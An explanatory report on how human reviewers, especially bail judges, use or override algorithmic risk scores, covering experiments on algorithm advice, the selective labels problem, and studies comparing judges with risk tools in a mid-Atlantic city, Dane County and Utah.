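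People can trust algorithms too much and still be too intolerant of their errors. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* asked respondents, for example, to imagine 100 offenders at risk of reoffending and estimate how many a computer program would wrongly clear. For both credit scoring and reoffending, respondents underestimated the number of errors but would accept even fewer than they expected. A reviewer with these beliefs might check too little at first, then lose confidence in a tool with an ordinary error rate after seeing its mistakes.

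Green and Chen argue that these results undermine a common defence of risk tools, that judges have the final say and can tell when to rely on the prediction. Their participants could not tell when to rely on it. Combining a forecast with one's own judgment may be harder than making a forecast alone.

### Unequal influence by race

The June 2018 experiment also tested whether people used the advice in the same way for Black and white defendants. Green and Chen measured influence by how far the advice moved the average forecast towards the algorithm's, as a share of the gap between the algorithm's forecast and the average forecast without advice. Suppose people without advice give a defendant an average risk of 30 per cent, the algorithm gives him 50 per cent, and people with advice give him an average of 42 per cent. The advice moved the average by 12 of a possible 20 points, so its influence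 is 0.6.

When the algorithm's forecast was lower than people's own, its influence was almost the same for Black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. People were therefore more willing to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants than for white defendants.

The effect on forecasts was small. Higher estimates from the algorithm raised the average forecast by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each defendant. The gap in influence also appeared only where the algorithm's forecast was about ten points above people's own. On its own, this is suggestive evidence of bias.

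Participants raised the algorithm's forecast in 30 per cent of cases involving Black defendants and 22 per cent of those involving white defendants. They lowered it in 29 and 37 per cent, respectively. Race did not explain the difference once the researchers accounted for other facts. Participants tended to raise the forecast for defendants who were young, had long criminal records, had missed court before or faced a violent charge, and some of these features were more common among Black defendants in the data.

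The algorithm had already taken those facts into account, so participants in effect counted them twice. A judge could make the same mistake by looking at a high score and then raising her estimate of the risk because of the defendant's record. Telling her to ignore race would not prevent this, because she may not be thinking about race. In the March 2019 experiment, Green and Chen again found racial bias in how people used the pretrial forecasts, whatever the format. They could not test for racial bias in how people used the loan forecasts, because the data did not record borrowers' race.

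### From crowdworkers to professionals

Crowdworkers have little money at stake. In June 2018, a participant who copied the algorithm throughout would have earned a bonus of about $1.61, compared with $1.51 for the average person without advice. A ten-cent difference gives participants little incentive to think carefully about 25 strangers. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowdworkers making decisions with AI, and only 47 mentioned both a basic payment and a bonus. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amount of basic pay.

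Participants made good algorithms' predictions less accurate both with a bonus, in Green and Chen's experiments, and without one, in the lie-detection and car-price experiments, so the lack of a bonus can't fully explain the poor results. But no bonus can put participants in a judge's position. A judge may worry about a newspaper story if someone she releases commits a crime, and that worry could make her more careful or simply harsher.

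The cases are also tidier than real ones. A judge may have police reports, victims' statements and arguments from two lawyers, some of them irrelevant or contradictory. Lin and colleagues used only consistent facts that bear on risk, and people still gained little from extra detail. Their results may therefore overstate how well people judge risk unaided. On the other hand, a short description leaves out rare, decisive facts like Meehl's broken leg. Green and Chen's participants knew only two facts that the pretrial algorithm lacked, race and gender, so the experiments could not show whether people make good use of information an algorithm doesn't have.

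Base rates and error rates in the laboratory may also differ from those at work. Half the accounts in the lie-detection experiment were false, and few employers would buy a detector that was right only 54 per cent of the time. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) notes that the records of reoffending used to check predictions are noisy. It could not compare crowdworkers with judges because no judges' predictions were available for the COMPAS cases it used. It adds that ordinary people do make some decisions in criminal courts, as jurors.

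Loconte and colleagues summarise an earlier study that compared how well laypeople and experts detected lies in the same kind of interview transcripts. Laypeople were right 54.7 per cent of the time and experts 59.4 per cent, while algorithms reached 69.4 or 77.3 per cent, depending on the features they used. Experts did only slightly better than laypeople, much as Grove and Meehl would have predicted. But neither group saw the algorithms' answers, so the study does not show whether experts are better than laypeople at correcting them.

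Judges may not perform like crowdworkers. In Dane County, the tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, whereas in Green and Chen's experiments the algorithm did better than people. The judge's training may have helped, but so may facts that emerged in court, and the tools and outcomes also differed.

Most laboratory experiments also last a single session. Half the participants in the June 2018 experiment finished within 12 minutes. A judge may use one tool for years, and might learn its weaknesses, stop checking it or come to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, about half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

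They propose measuring the changes separately. To measure the effect of growing used to advice, researchers can compare people who have had it on every case with people getting it for the first time. To measure whether experienced users' own judgment has improved or declined, researchers can take the advice away and compare those users with people who never had it. A trial that makes both comparisons would give some people advice throughout, give others none, and start or stop it for the rest at staggered times.

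The Dane County trial showed judges the tool's advice in randomly chosen cases. This design can give misleading results if what a judge learns from the tool in one case affects her next decision without it. An earlier analysis of the trial found no such carry-over, but Wang and Baiocchi note that its test may have been too weak to detect it.

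## How to judge overrides when some outcomes are never seen

Judges never learn how the defendants they detained would have behaved if released, and lenders and employers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper of that title by Lakkaraju and colleagues. The labels are recorded outcomes, and they are selective because an earlier human decision determined which cases have one. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and social media moderation.

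D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. He could check repayment records when the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but not when it would have approved an applicant whom an officer had refused, because no loan had been made. He adds that the errors a lender can see, such as defaults, mostly hurt the lender, while wrongful refusals, which it cannot see, mostly hurt the applicants.

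*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a further complication with bail. A defendant who pays his bail goes free, so the court sees how he behaves, but he now has a financial reason to turn up for hearings. Angelova and colleagues count him as released, while Ben-Michael and colleagues treat how he would have behaved without bail as unknown.

### An example with 100 disputed defendants

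Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 140 of those released offend, a rate of 20 per cent. An algorithm that also released 700 would have released 600 of the same people and 100 whom she detained.

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would detain |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge released** | 600 defendants, 105 offended | 100 defendants, 35 offended |
| **Judge detained** | 100 defendants, outcomes unknown | 200 defendants, outcomes unknown |

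The 600 people whom both the judge and the algorithm would release add the same 105 offences to each total, and the 200 whom both would detain add none. The algorithm therefore does better only if fewer than 35 of the 100 people whom it would have released and the judge detained would have offended. Its rate could be anywhere from 15.0 per cent (105 ÷ 700), if none of them would have offended, to 29.3 per cent (205 ÷ 700), if all of them would have. The judge's rate of 20 per cent falls within that range, so we cannot tell from her records alone whether she or the algorithm predicts better.

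Data on the people the judge released are not enough to show whether the algorithm would have done better. Of the 600 whom the algorithm would also have released, 17.5 per cent offended, compared with 20 per cent of everyone she released. But the algorithm would also have released 100 people she detained, and they might not have offended at the same rate as the 600. She may have detained them because of information the algorithm did not have, such as a threat made in court. If 40 of them would have offended, the algorithm's rate would be 20.7 per cent and the judge would be the better predictor.

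Adjusting for recorded differences between released and detained defendants does not solve this problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains an exact answer only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded facts. In a bail court, this means that when two defendants have identical records, the judge's decision about which one to release is unrelated to how they would behave if released. The assumption therefore rules out judges having useful information beyond the record, which is the main thing human review is supposed to add.

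De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the decision-maker knows nothing beyond the record. They suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes using decisions on which experts are consistent. This may help train an algorithm, but it can't test the experts, because it assumes they are right when they agree.

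### Why both must release the same number

Suppose we could see every outcome. At the court's official cut-off, the algorithm would release 800 defendants, and 176 of them (22 per cent) would offend. The judge's rate is lower, at 20 per cent, but she released 100 fewer people. If the court lowered the cut-off until the algorithm also released 700, 133 of them (19 per cent) would offend. The judge is therefore stricter than the official policy and slightly worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release.

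Angelova and colleagues use this comparison to study bail judges. For each judge, they find the cut-off at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as she does, and calculate

judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

Misconduct here means missing court or being rearrested, and the rate covers only released defendants. If a judge accepts the algorithm's ranking of defendants but prefers to release more or fewer of them, the difference is zero, no matter how many recommendations she overrides. The difference is positive if she ranks defendants less accurately than the algorithm and negative if she ranks them more accurately.

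Fixing the release rate also removes the need to decide how much worse one type of error is than the other. If the judge and the algorithm each release 700 people from the same group, whichever releases more people who go on to offend also detains more people who would not have. The comparison can't show whether 700 is the right number to release, which depends on how the court weighs a possible crime against time in jail.

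### Bounds

The range from 15.0 to 29.3 per cent requires no assumption about how the detained defendants would have behaved, but ranges of this kind are often too wide to be useful. When Angelova and colleagues calculated them for 62 judges, the share who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

Ben-Michael and colleagues cite Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) for general ways to bound an algorithm's performance. One way to narrow the range is to assume a limit on how much riskier detained defendants could be than released ones with similar records. Suppose released defendants whose records resemble those of the disputed 100 offended 20 per cent of the time. If the disputed defendants would have offended at between 1 and 1.5 times that rate, the algorithm's overall rate is between 17.9 and 19.3 per cent, and it beats the judge. It loses only if they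 would have offended at more than 1.75 times that rate. The data cannot rule that out, but people who know the court can debate whether a ratio that high is plausible.

### Approving some refused cases at random

A lender can observe the missing outcomes directly by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and recording who repays. Staff must not choose the sample, and the lender has to treat these borrowers like any others. If it gives them only very small loans, for example, the results may not show how well they would repay larger ones.

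The sample also has to be large. If a court released 20 of the disputed defendants at random and 6 offended, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 54 per cent. That range includes the break-even rate of 35 per cent, so the result would be inconclusive. If the court released 400 such defendants and 120 offended, the range would shrink to about 25.5 to 34.5 per cent, just low enough to favour the algorithm. A lender can budget for the extra defaults, but a court would find it much harder to defend releasing people by lottery after a judge had decided to detain them.

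### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release many more people than others. A lenient judge therefore releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and the records show how those defendants behave. D'Amour reports that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed assessing an algorithm against the decision-maker who approves the most cases, because that person's cases have the fewest unseen outcomes.

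Angelova and colleagues extrapolate from the records of all the judges. In the invented example, they would start with the 700 of every 1,000 defendants whom the algorithm would release. Suppose that judges who release 80 per cent of this group have an offending rate of 17 per cent among those they release, and that the rate is 18 per cent for judges who release 90 per cent. A straight line through these points reaches 19 per cent at a release rate of 100 per cent. Random assignment gives every judge a similar mix of defendants, so about 133 of the first judge's 700 would have offended if all had been released. Her records already include 105 of them, which leaves 28 among the disputed 100. That is fewer than 35, so the algorithm does better than the judge.

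The result depends on the shape of the line. If even the most lenient judges detain a few very dangerous people, the true rate could rise sharply near the end of the line. If it were 21 per cent instead of 19, 42 of the disputed defendants would have offended and the judge would have done better than the algorithm. The risk is smallest where some judges release almost everyone below the cut-off, because the line then needs little extending. In the real data, the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants was 14.7 per cent with a straight line and 13.5 per cent with a more flexible one. The main finding, that about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, changed little. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, the share was still at least 87 per cent.

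Cases also have to be assigned to judges nearly at random. The judges in this study worked rotating shifts, so the researchers compared judges within similar shifts and checked that their defendants had similar recorded characteristics. A court where lawyers could steer cases towards particular judges would not meet this requirement.

The method also assumes that judges affect defendants' behaviour only by deciding whether to release them. But judges in this city could also order drug treatment or supervision. If lenient judges did so more often and it prevented offences, the line would end too low and make the algorithm look better than it is.

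The method avoids the common assumption that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would, plus others. Angelova and colleagues note that this amounts to assuming all judges predict equally well, which would defeat the purpose of the study. But the method is better suited to assessing a court than an individual judge, because even with 37,855 cases, the estimates for single judges were generally too imprecise to rate them reliably.

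### Withholding the recommendation at random

Dane County cases were randomly assigned to come with or without the tool's recommendation, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could measure how the advice changed both types of error, even though one type cannot be observed.

In a hypothetical trial, defendants are randomly split into two groups of 1,000. Without advice, the judge releases 700 people in the first group, of whom 560 behave and 140 offend. With advice, she releases 720 in the second group, of whom 580 behave and 140 offend. Apart from chance, the two groups contain the same number of people who would behave if released. If 20 more of them are free in the second group, 20 fewer must be in jail, so the advice prevented 20 needless detentions. We can work this out without knowing the total number of needless detentions.

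The recommendation must affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. This condition could fail if a judge told a defendant that the tool had rated him high-risk, because knowing that might change his behavior. The advice in one case also must not influence the judge's decisions in other cases, and Wang and Baiocchi worried that it might have in this trial.

Comparing the judge with the tool alone still gives only a range. D'Amour shows that with only one group of decisions, the width of the range depends on how often the person refuses a case that the algorithm would approve. This was fairly rare in Dane County. When the judge decided without advice, she disagreed with the tool in 284 of 943 cases. In 195 of these, she released someone without cash bail against the tool's recommendation, so the outcome was visible. In the other 89, she imposed cash bail when the tool recommended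 release without it, so the outcome of that release was never seen. Combining the data from the two groups narrowed the range further.

### Planted errors

Researchers can also insert wrong outputs into cases with known answers and count how many the reviewer changes. This measures the detection rate directly, and mixing in correct outputs lets them measure the rate of mistaken overrides too. The method works best for errors that reviewers can find in the case file, such as a score that still counts a dismissed charge. Wrong predictions are harder to insert because researchers need cases with known outcomes, which usually come from people who were approved.

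The test assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* warns that many experiments use simulated advice with a preset accuracy, whereas real AI systems' judgments tend to correlate with people's. If the same cases are hard for both the algorithm and the reviewer, the real errors will be concentrated where she is least able to notice them. Errors planted at random will often fall in easy cases and make her look better at catching errors than she is.

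Reviewers may also behave differently during a test. They may check more carefully if they know about it, or if errors become unusually frequent.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong or incomplete

All these designs rely on recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. Suppose 100 released defendants live in each of two districts, and 30 in each district commit a new crime. Police patrol one district heavily and catch 20 of the 30, but catch only 10 in the other. An algorithm trained on rearrests will rate people from the first district twice as risky. A judge who correctly treats the districts alike will seem to predict worse than the algorithm when both are scored on rearrests, and random assignment will not remove this error.

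More data won't necessarily help either. If the outcome is rearrest, a defendant's address may help the algorithm predict where police patrol instead of who offends. Extra information could therefore make a risk algorithm worse, contrary to a widespread view described in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*.

Medical records have similar faults. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* distinguishes random errors in recorded diagnoses from systematic ones, such as repeated underdiagnosis of one group of patients. Random errors can make a model look less accurate than it is. Systematic errors can make a model look more accurate than a doctor who is actually better, if the model has learned to repeat those errors and the doctor has not.

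Researchers can check whether their results hold when they measure a different outcome. Angelova and colleagues found much the same pattern when they counted only missed court dates, which probably depend less on policing than arrests do. Skewed arrest records are therefore less likely to explain their main finding.

A correct prediction may also fail to show which decision is right. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the defendant would have offended without it. But some defendants would offend with or without bail, so setting it would not prevent their offences. Distinguishing them from defendants whom bail would deter requires stronger assumptions, because nobody can observe the same defendant under both decisions.

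Finally, a reviewer may have legitimate aims that the outcome does not measure. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it was fair to judge them by misconduct. If a judge broke this rule by favouring defendants with jobs, for example, her results would show that she fell short of her legal duty, but not that she was bad at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues warn that their method is difficult to apply to sentencing and university admissions, which have several permitted aims.

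Success can be hard to define when selecting future doctors. *Artificial or intelligent?* describes a long-standing "criterion problem" in medical selection, the lack of agreement on what makes a good doctor. If a medical school measures success by exam marks, a tutor who overrides a score to admit a kind and patient applicant with weaker predicted marks will probably seem to have made a mistake, even if the applicant becomes the sort of doctor the school wants.

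## Bail judges who depart from the risk score

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, tested whether an algorithm could predict better than judges by comparing bail decisions in New York City with those a machine-learning algorithm would have made. Angelova and colleagues cite it as influential evidence that an algorithm can substantially outperform a bail judge working alone. It did not examine what happens when a judge sees the prediction and can overrule it, which economists studied later.

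The results of two later studies on that question seem to conflict. In a large mid-Atlantic city, most judges did worse than the tool they were overruling, whereas in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge tended to do better.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

The mid-Atlantic city was one of the first places in the United States to give bail judges a risk tool. Angelova and colleagues studied bail decisions there from October 2016 to March 2020. The tool adds points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommends detention for defendants with a new-arrest score of 6 and release for everyone else, usually with regular check-ins. Though simple, the tool predicted misconduct among released defendants about as well as an algorithm like the one Kleinberg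 and colleagues had built.

Judges see the scores and the recommendation in a report that also contains facts the tool does not use, such as the defendant's address and a full description of the charges. A pretrial officer can add warnings and suggest an override. In one report that Angelova and colleagues reproduce, the tool recommended release with in-person reporting for a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The officer recommended a harsher decision, citing a threat to others, signs of mental illness and an earlier release on similar charges.

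Judges generally decided based on this report before the hearing began. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended. Most of the private information these judges had was therefore in writing.

The tool recommended detention for 16 per cent of defendants, and judges released 54 per cent of them. It recommended release for the other 84 per cent, and judges detained 12 per cent of those, sometimes by setting bail that the defendant did not pay. Overall, judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations. They still took the tool into account, as the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points between scores of 5 and 6, where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

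### What the overrides cost

About 15.9 per cent of released defendants missed court or were rearrested. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with those the tool would have made if it had released the same share of defendants. They estimate that overrides raised this misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 per cent of that rate. Following the tool's ranking would have prevented about 300 offences a year without detaining more people.

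The researchers estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and that 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The second estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 41 to 97 per cent. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 per cent figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

Judges appear to have done worse than a lottery because the defendants they detained were, on average, less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. If the court had released everyone, the estimated misconduct rate would have been 14.7 per cent, which is lower than the rate among the people judges chose to release. Since judges released 83 per cent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 per cent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. That figure is uncertain, because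 an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 per cent estimate changes it by about six points. The detained defendants may therefore have been somewhat riskier than the released ones, but there is little sign that judges were good at identifying the riskiest people.

Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could have released everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, and had a lower misconduct rate among those released. They value the extra earnings and government benefits for these additional people at about $58 million a year. But the number of defendants who offended would have risen from about 132 to 147 per 1,000, because more people would have been free.

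Judges' release rates ranged from just over 70 per cent of defendants to more than 95 per cent. Even among judges with similar release rates, some had much higher rates of misconduct among the defendants they released. To check whether this was just luck, the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges who did badly compared with the tool in the first half tended to do badly in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise.

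Experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor made no clear difference to how well a judge performed. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but this could be a chance result, since the researchers tested eight characteristics on only 62 judges. How often a judge overrode the tool was also unrelated to performance.

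When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool. The weighting allows for the possibility that judges tolerated some misconduct, such as missed hearings, in order to prevent serious crimes.

The researchers also compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to offend. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the tool would have had, and these tended to be the more accurate judges, so judges were not generally giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

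### How the better judges differed

About 10 per cent of judges did better than the tool. Estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues called a judge low-skill if there was at least a 90 per cent chance that he or she did worse than the tool, and high-skill otherwise. In the comparisons below, a judge with an 80 per cent chance of having done worse therefore counts as high-skill.

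High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. The researchers therefore looked for differences in how they used private information. They built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the facts the tool used. Such a model reflects how judges usually weigh those facts but leaves out everything else that affects their decisions, including private information, mood and inconsistency. High-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the omitted factors were useful on balance. Low-skill judges did worse than the model of theirs, so for them the omitted factors were mostly noise.

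Low-skill judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the aggravating factors in the pretrial officer's notes, which predict misconduct much better. The report gave these judges both kinds of fact, but the tool's score used neither.

They also set money bail more often, and their results were particularly poor among defendants released on it. Money bail makes release depend partly on whether a defendant can pay, so it can free dangerous defendants who have savings and keep harmless ones who don't in jail. High-skill judges more often ordered drug treatment or counselling. If those programmes prevented misconduct, some of these judges' apparent skill at prediction may have come from choosing better release conditions.

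Low-skill judges also overreacted after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, even though that case provides almost no information about the next defendant. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, shows these judges' release rate falling by about 12 percentage points within two work periods of such a case. High-skill judges' rate hardly changed.

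The extra detentions were largely of people with low risk scores, especially those who resembled the typical person arrested for a violent crime. Angelova and colleagues found no detectable change in the misconduct rate among the people these judges still released. If the judges had become better at identifying dangerous defendants, that rate should have fallen.

Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges to rank what mattered to them when they set money bail. High-skill and low-skill judges gave similar answers about the facts the tool already used. Low-skill judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges put more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The researchers suggest teaching judges to focus on the relevant factors that the tool leaves out. The study did not test such training, and judges who learned to name the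 right factors might still misjudge them in individual cases.

Public pressure can make judges follow the risk score more often, but it does not seem to make up for a lack of skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout.

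### The Dane County trial

Dane County used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. It scores defendants on their age and eight facts about their criminal history. Like the city's tool, it rates the risks of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and it adds a warning flag for violence. Each jurisdiction uses its own formula to turn the scores into advice. In Dane County the advice was either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit.

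From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges received the PSA for half of the first hearings. Staff numbered cases in order of arrival, which made the split effectively random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and was supposed to consider factors such as the defendant's ties to the community.

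Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 284 of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it, and in 232 of the 948 where the judge did. Seeing the recommendation therefore reduced the rate of disagreement by less than a fifth. About a quarter of defendants in each group got cash bail, so the recommendation changed who got it more than how many did.

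The judge's total error rate was about the same with and without the recommendations, counting as errors both needless cash bail and signature bonds for people who then missed court or were rearrested. There was also no clear sign that seeing the recommendations helped the judge choose which ones to reject.

The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended needless cash bail more often. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the tool's advice, the tool would have recommended cash bail for 195 people to whom the judge gave a signature bond. If violent arrests were as common among these people as in the whole trial, at about 5 per cent, the tool would have been right in about 10 of these cases and the judge in about 185.

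Outcomes are missing for the other 89 disagreements, in which only the judge chose cash bail. But even if the tool was right about all 89, the judge would have made 185 − 10 − 89 = 86 more correct decisions than the tool. This simplified version of the researchers' calculation shows how they could conclude that the tool made significantly more errors about violence despite the missing outcomes. For more common outcomes, such as any new arrest, the missing cases matter more and the overall comparison was less clear.

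The result also depends on how much weight needless cash bail is given relative to wrongly releasing someone. For violent arrests, the data favoured the judge over the tool when needless cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a wrongful release. For missed court dates, it had to count at least 1.63 times as much. Below those weights, the comparison was inconclusive. The data did not clearly favour the tool at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

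Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the judge should have seen or followed the PSA only in some cases. The best rule they found was to use it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag. Showing the PSA selectively would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open large language model from 2024, and asked it to decide between release and cash bail. Like the PSA, it was harsher than the judge and produced more needless cash bail. They tested only one model with one set of instructions, so the result is little evidence of what a model designed and tested for bail decisions could do.

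### The trial's final results

The full trial confirmed that the advice changed decisions more than it changed outcomes. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the results for the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, commissioners (the court officers who conduct first hearings) gave signature bonds to 45 per cent when the PSA was available and 58 per cent when it was not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

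When the PSA was available, about 28 per cent of all defendants were rearrested before their cases ended, compared with 27 per cent when it was not. This difference was not statistically significant. The PSA also had no significant effect on violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. That evidence is limited because it covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail. If commissioners kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, those released would be less risky than high scorers in general.

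The other explanation is that cash bail seldom changed whether defendants offended. The researchers estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would offend with a signature bond but not with cash bail. If so, even a commissioner who identified all of them could have prevented misconduct by only about 50 defendants in every 1,000. Perfectly predicting who would offend would therefore have been of limited use in choosing between a bond and cash bail.

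The summary does not compare the commissioners with the tool alone, so that comparison still depends on the interim data. The county ended randomization without waiting for the results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the final findings four years later, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

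### Why the results differ

Judges in the city and in Dane County overrode their tools in very similar ways. The table below compares them with judges in a third trial, in Utah. The "stricter option" is detention in the city and cash bail in Dane County. In Utah, it is cash bail for the judges and anything stricter than unconditional release for the tool.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA shown |
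|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended the stricter option | 16% | 35% | 36% |
| Judges chose the stricter option | 17% | 26% | 76% |
| Judges overrode advice to release | 12% | 11% | 72% |
| Judges overrode stricter advice | 54% | 48% | 16% |

Judges in both the city and Dane County rejected about half of the stricter recommendations and just over a tenth of the lenient ones. The difference in results must therefore come from which defendants' recommendations they rejected, how good the tools were, or how the researchers compared the judges with the tools.

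The method of comparison explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges and the tool ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's recommendations unchanged, which tested the ranking and the cut-off together. Including the cut-off might not have mattered much on average in the city, because the tool and the judges there were about equally strict, but in Dane County the tool was considerably stricter than the judge.

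Strictness alone could account for the tool's extra errors about violence. In the 943 cases without advice, the tool recommended cash bail for 344 people and the judge set it for 238. Suppose the 106 extra people had been chosen at random. At a violent arrest rate of 5 per cent, about 100 would have got cash bail needlessly and about 5 correctly, a net loss of roughly 95 correct decisions, which is more than the judge's minimum lead of 86. The PSA could therefore have ranked defendants by risk as well as the judge did, or better, and still have made more errors.

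So the Dane County result is good evidence against letting that recommendation decide cases automatically, but much weaker evidence that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. The city result has the opposite limitation, because it tests the tool's ranking but not its official cut-off.

Whether the PSA's recommendations are too harsh depends on the local court. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the tool in four Utah counties, where judges were far harsher than the tool. When they did not see its advice, they set cash bail for about 80 per cent of the people it would have released. A comparison would probably show that the Utah judges imposed more needless cash bail than the tool would have, the reverse of Dane County. The scores come from the same formula in both places, and Dane County could have made its advice more lenient without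 changing them.

The tools may also have differed in quality. The city developed its tool locally, tested it on its own defendants and updated it several times. The PSA uses the same scoring everywhere, and Danser and colleagues suspect that it worked poorly in Dane County. A judge is more likely to improve on a weak tool, as the break-even calculation for overrides implies.

Dane County's judge may also have had better information. City judges usually decided from a report before a brief video hearing. In Dane County, the judge had the officer's account of the arrest, and the lawyers on both sides could see the PSA when it was available. The lawyers' arguments might have drawn attention to facts the tool had missed. Neither study measured the value of the hearing.

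The number of judges also matters. The city study covered 62, and about one in ten did better than the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat the decisions in Dane County as those of a single judge. One or a few unusually good judges could explain the Dane County result, even if most American judges are like those in the city. The effect a trial measures can depend on how its judges respond to risk scores, so *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from the trial to simulate judges who respond in different ways.

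### Evidence that could settle it

The most direct test would repeat the Dane County comparison at equal strictness. Researchers could raise the PSA's cut-off until it recommended cash bail for about 25 per cent of defendants, as the judge did, and then compare the errors. Some outcomes would still be missing, so the result would again be a range. But if the judge still did better, a difference in strictness could not explain it. Using the full trial, which has more than twice as many cases as the interim data, would reduce the uncertainty due to chance.

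A court with many judges could combine the strengths of both studies by assigning cases to judges at random, as the city nearly did, and withholding the recommendation at random, as Dane County did. Researchers could then see whether the judges who rank defendants well without advice also override it well. If so, a court could look for good reviewers before giving them a tool. To rate judges individually, the trial would need far more cases than the city study had.

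The Utah trial already has some of these advantages. It includes 9,855 first arrests and judges in four counties. The judges made the first bail decision without a hearing, using only files that the researchers also obtained, including the officers' descriptions of the arrests. The researchers could therefore compare defendants who looked alike to the judge in nearly every respect. In Dane County, a judge might have reacted to something in the courtroom that researchers could not see.

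As in Dane County, the PSA's advice changed Utah judges' decisions only modestly. Their decisions matched it in about 42 per cent of cases when they did not see it and 48 per cent when they did. The rearrest figures suggest that both the PSA's advice and the judges' decisions reflected useful information about risk. Among defendants whom judges released without seeing the advice, 17.4 per cent of those for whom the PSA recommended stricter treatment were rearrested within two years, against 9.8 per cent of those for whom it also recommended release. Among all defendants for whom the PSA recommended release, 14.0 per cent of those to whom judges gave cash bail were rearrested, against 9.8 per cent of those they released.

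Imai and colleagues caution that one cannot tell from such raw figures who decided better. Cash bail may have changed how people behaved, by keeping some in jail for a time or causing others to lose their jobs. The researchers therefore propose judging each decision by what the defendant would have done with and without cash bail. Cash bail is needless for a defendant who would not offend either way, useful for one it would stop from offending, and harmful for one who would offend only because of it.

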